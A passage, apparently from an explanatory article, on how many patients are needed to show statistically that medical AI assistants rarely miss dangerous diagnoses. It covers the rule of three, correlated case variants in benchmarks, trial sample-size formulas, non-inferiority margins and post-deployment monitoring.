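| 25 | 12% | 120 a day |
| 100 | 3% | 30 a day |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every ten days |

One error raises the limit to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, so about 47,000 cases would then be needed to support a limit of 1 in 10,000.

MedSafe-Dx includes 25 patients with pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, and only the Llama models missed any of them. Each of the other models could still have a true miss rate as high as about 12%, more than twice what the Swedish doctors would accept for emergencies with chest pain. Showing a rate below 5% would take 60 such patients in a row without a miss. The Boston study of Google's chatbot AMIE has the same limitation. Physicians did not have to stop any of its roughly 100 chats, but the true rate of chats that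 need stopping could still be up to about 3%.

The test cases must also be ones where the error could happen. A tool can't miss a heart attack in a patient with a sore throat, so thousands of easy consultations provide little evidence of how often it misses heart attacks. To show that a tool misses fewer than 1% of acute coronary cases, testers need 300 such patients and no misses. Harskamp and colleagues report that about 5% of acute chest pain is acute coronary syndrome and that chest pain accounts for 0.7–2.7% of GP consultations. At those rates, finding 300 patients would take about 220,000 to 860,000 consultations.

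### Why variants of a case don't count as new patients

The rule of three assumes that each case tests the tool independently. NOHARM's 1,100 items are 100 cases plus ten variants of each. A model that handles one version of a case correctly will probably handle most of the others, and an error on one version may recur in all of them. A perfect run on all 1,100 items would therefore not justify an upper limit of 3 ÷ 1,100, or 0.27%. If the model always got either every version of a case right or every version wrong, the limit would be 3 ÷ 100, or 3%.

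The number of independent cases usually lies between these extremes. With *m* versions of each case and a correlation *r* between their results, it is roughly the total number of items divided by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*. If *r* were 0.5, NOHARM's 1,100 items would be equivalent to about 183 independent cases. Wu and colleagues allow for this by keeping all the versions of a case together when they calculate uncertainty. Variants are still useful for testing whether wording changes the advice, as long as nobody counts them as extra patients.

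Several patients with the same disease can provide less evidence than their number suggests, because models tend to miss particular diseases repeatedly. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5 on MedSafe-Dx, with a plausible range of 69.5 to 77.3 if the list of diseases is fixed. When Cortico also allowed for a different selection of diseases, the range widened to 56.6 to 87.3, and the number of model pairs with clearly different scores fell from 140 to 86 out of 190. The wider range is more relevant to a GP, whose patients have many diseases that the test doesn't include.

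### How many patients a trial needs

A comparison between patients with and without the tool needs even more people, because both groups will have some serious events. In the Penda trial, there were 33 deaths or hospital admissions among 9,691 enrolled patients, a rate of about 0.34%. Suppose the rate without an assistant is 0.35%, and an assistant really reduces it by a quarter, to about 0.26%. The usual formula for the number of patients in each group is:

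*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of mistaking chance for a real difference to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (its power). The result is about 62,600 patients per group, or 125,000 in total. It is this large mainly because the formula divides by the square of a very small difference. Detecting a halving of the rate would take only about 13,400 patients per group.

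Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so a trial that randomises clinicians needs more patients than one that randomises patients. Agweyu and colleagues planned for 50% more, and the same increase would bring the total here to about 188,000. This is similar to the result of simulations they cite, which suggest that detecting modest differences in rare events would require more than 100,000 patients. At the pace of the Penda trial, enrolling 188,000 people would take about four and a half years, and developers would have replaced the model many times by then.

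Early safety checks in a trial are unlikely to reveal rare harm. An independent board reviewed the Penda trial after the first 1,000 patients and could have recommended stopping it. About half of those patients would have seen a clinician who had the assistant. Even if none of that half had come to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could have been as high as 0.6%, well above the rate in the whole trial.

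### Ways to manage with fewer patients

Testers can collect dangerous cases deliberately instead of waiting for them. MedSafe-Dx does this with 25 synthetic patients for each of 20 dangerous diseases. With real records, a health service could gather 300 confirmed heart attacks from hospitals and give the tool what each patient first told a GP or telephone service. The sample should include patients whom the GP sent home, because a collection of obvious cases would make the tool look safer than it is. Such a sample can show how often the tool misses heart attacks, though it leaves out those that no hospital recognised. Testers would also need ordinary patients to measure how many healthy people the tool would refer.

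A trial can aim to rule out a stated amount of extra harm instead of proving a benefit. The largest increase researchers would tolerate is called the non-inferiority margin. Suppose serious events occur in 3.5 of every 1,000 patients and the tool makes no difference. Ruling out one extra event per 1,000 takes about 55,000 patients per group, before any allowance for clustering. Ruling out two extra takes about 14,000 per group, but a tool that raises serious events by more than half could pass a trial with that margin.

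Researchers have to set the margin before they see the results, or they can pick one that the tool happens to meet. The Penda trial did not set one in advance. Based on its results, the tool is unlikely to cause more than about one extra treatment failure per 1,000 patients, an increase many people would tolerate, but it could cause about three extra deaths or hospital admissions per 1,000.

Pooling trials would help, but reaching 125,000 patients would take about 13 trials the size of Penda's, all recording the same serious events in the same way. The trials would probably test different models in different countries, so the pooled result would describe assistants of this kind in general, and a dangerous product could go unnoticed among a dozen safe ones.

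Large-scale monitoring can reach these numbers fastest, but only if somebody finds the errors. Suppose 30,000 patients use a chatbot and its maker learns of no severe errors. If the maker would hear about every severe error, the upper limit on their rate is 1 in 10,000. If it would hear about only one in five, the limit is 1 in 2,000. A maker can estimate the share of errors it hears about by having clinicians follow up a random sample of patients in full and checking how many of the errors they find it already knew about.

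Monitoring also finds errors only after patients have received the advice. If the true rate were 1 in 2,000, about 15 of those 30,000 patients would get dangerously wrong advice before monitoring was complete. A health service could reduce that number by having clinicians check every decision for the first few thousand patients.
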